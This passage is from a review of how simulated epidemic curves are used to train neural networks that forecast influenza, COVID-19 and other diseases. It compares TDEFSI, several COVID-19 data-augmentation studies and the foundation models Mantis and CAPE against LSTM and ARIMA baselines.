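In New Jersey, TDEFSI's error was 26–29% lower than that of the LSTM trained on real data at every range from one to five weeks ahead. In Virginia, it was 8% lower at one week and 11% lower at two weeks, but about 4% higher at four and five weeks. Wang and colleagues note that both of New Jersey's test seasons were larger than any in its training data, while Virginia's resembled earlier ones. TDEFSI's simulated training data could include seasons as large as New Jersey's, which the LSTM had never seen.

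The comparison does not isolate the effect of the simulated data, because TDEFSI also has a different design. For example, it takes in values from the same week of five earlier seasons. A version without that input still had 18–25% lower error than the LSTM in New Jersey, so the design probably does not explain the whole gain. But in Virginia, that version was 12–14% worse than the LSTM at forecasting four and five weeks ahead. Seasonal ARIMA had a lower percentage error than TDEFSI in both states at every forecast horizon, which suggests that TDEFSI's advantage was mainly in weeks with many cases.

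TDEFSI was more accurate than EpiFast, the simulator it learned from. Wang and colleagues suggest that fitting EpiFast to noisy counts often produces a poor set of parameters, whereas the network learns from many sets. When they made the simulations less realistic by leaving out vaccination, TDEFSI's forecasts became less accurate on nearly every measure.

### Simulated COVID-19 waves

Early in a pandemic, there are no past seasons to train a model on. Kleissl and colleagues added 100 simulated SIR epidemics to Germany's first weeks of COVID-19 data and trained a small probabilistic network to forecast the next seven days. Its forecast from March 13, 2020 was better than the same network's forecast when trained only on real counts. This is a single example, which they show in a graph without giving the size of the improvement.

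The simulations also covered only a narrow range of early growth rates, with cases initially doubling every 3.1 to 3.6 days. It would have been hard to know the growth rate that precisely in mid-March 2020, so a fairer test would have used a much wider range.

Fong and Yeung (2023), in *Deep COVID-19 Forecasting for Multiple States with Data Augmentation*, tested simulated data over a longer period. Their US entry in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub used no simulated data and had a 20% lower weighted interval score (WIS) than the baseline for deaths. They added simulations for Germany, which has only 16 states and had less varied waves than the US. They fitted a compartment model to the latest two to four weeks of data in each state, drew new parameters close to the fitted ones, and ran the model forward to simulate plausible next waves.

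They used these simulated curves mainly for validation, which means deciding when to stop training and which of the trained networks to keep. Researchers usually hold back the newest real data for this, but using simulated curves let the networks train on that data as well. The table shows how this changed the errors of three networks between June 2021 and January 2022.

| Network | Absolute error | WIS |
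|---|---|---|
| Fong and Yeung's transformer | −10% | +2% |
| Graph network | −4% | −5% |
| LSTM | −2% | +18% |

The median forecasts of all three networks became more accurate, but the full distributions of two became worse. Fong and Yeung found that the forecasts often became more confident the faster cases rose or fell, although sudden changes should make them less certain. They suspect that the simulated curves were too smooth and too similar. Adding the curves to the transformer's training data instead, in a test that ran to February 2022, reduced its absolute error by less than 1% but raised its WIS by 8%.

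Awais and colleagues compared real and simulated training data for the first wave in Italy and Spain. They trained networks on the period from lockdown to July 1, 2020, and forecast the following two weeks. An autoregressive network, which predicts the number of infected people from the two previous values, did much better with simulated data, particularly in Italy. A network whose only input was the date showed no clear improvement. These results also appear only in graphs, so the size of the gain is unknown.

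The simulated data in this study contain no additional epidemics. Awais and colleagues fitted the SIR model to the real counts day by day, then used it to produce five values per day instead of one. The gain must therefore come from something other than extra epidemics, perhaps smoother and more closely spaced points. A related study, *Augmented data and neural networks for robust epidemic forecasting* (2025), makes the same kind of comparison for Italy's second wave, with a test period of only ten days.

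### Training on many simulated diseases

Newer projects simulate many diseases so that a single network can forecast an outbreak it has no data on. *Mantis* (Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues, 2025) presents a foundation model trained entirely on mechanistic simulations and compares it with 48 other models on six diseases. *Reservoir* (2026) describes the collection these simulations come from. Public health agencies in several countries now use Mantis to help follow outbreaks.

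Liu and colleagues built a similar model, CAPE. Their simulator randomly assembles compartment models from 12 compartments, such as exposed, vaccinated and hospitalized people, and more than 20 kinds of transition between them. This avoids depending on a single set of equations that could be wrong. They trained one version of CAPE on these simulations alone and another on both the simulations and records of seven real diseases.

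Across the 17 test diseases, the two versions had average squared errors of 0.161 and 0.154, well below ARIMA's 0.235. But most of that lead comes from influenza, on which ARIMA did extremely badly. For the other 16 diseases, the averages were 0.143 for the version trained only on simulations, 0.137 for the version with real data and 0.142 for ARIMA. Matching ARIMA is still useful for a model that has never trained on a real outbreak, because a health agency could use the model for a new disease straight away.

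Variety in the training data seems to matter more than close resemblance to the test disease. Liu and colleagues sorted the 17 diseases into four groups by the similarity of their epidemic curves, then trained CAPE on the same number of real examples from different combinations of groups. The error was 0.338 when the examples came from the test disease's own group, 0.324 when they came only from the other groups, and 0.309 when they came from all four.

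Simulated data were also about as useful as real data from other diseases. In a test on six diseases with a simpler version of the model, the average error was 1.047 after training on simulations and 1.070 after training on real records. The error was 1.987 for a model trained on neither, but that model may have had little or no training at all, because Liu and colleagues used each disease's whole record as test data. Neither source made much difference for influenza, where the error was 0.805 without the extra training, 0.803 with simulations and 0.835 with real data from other diseases. Liu and colleagues think influenza is hard to forecast because of its sharp seasonal spikes.
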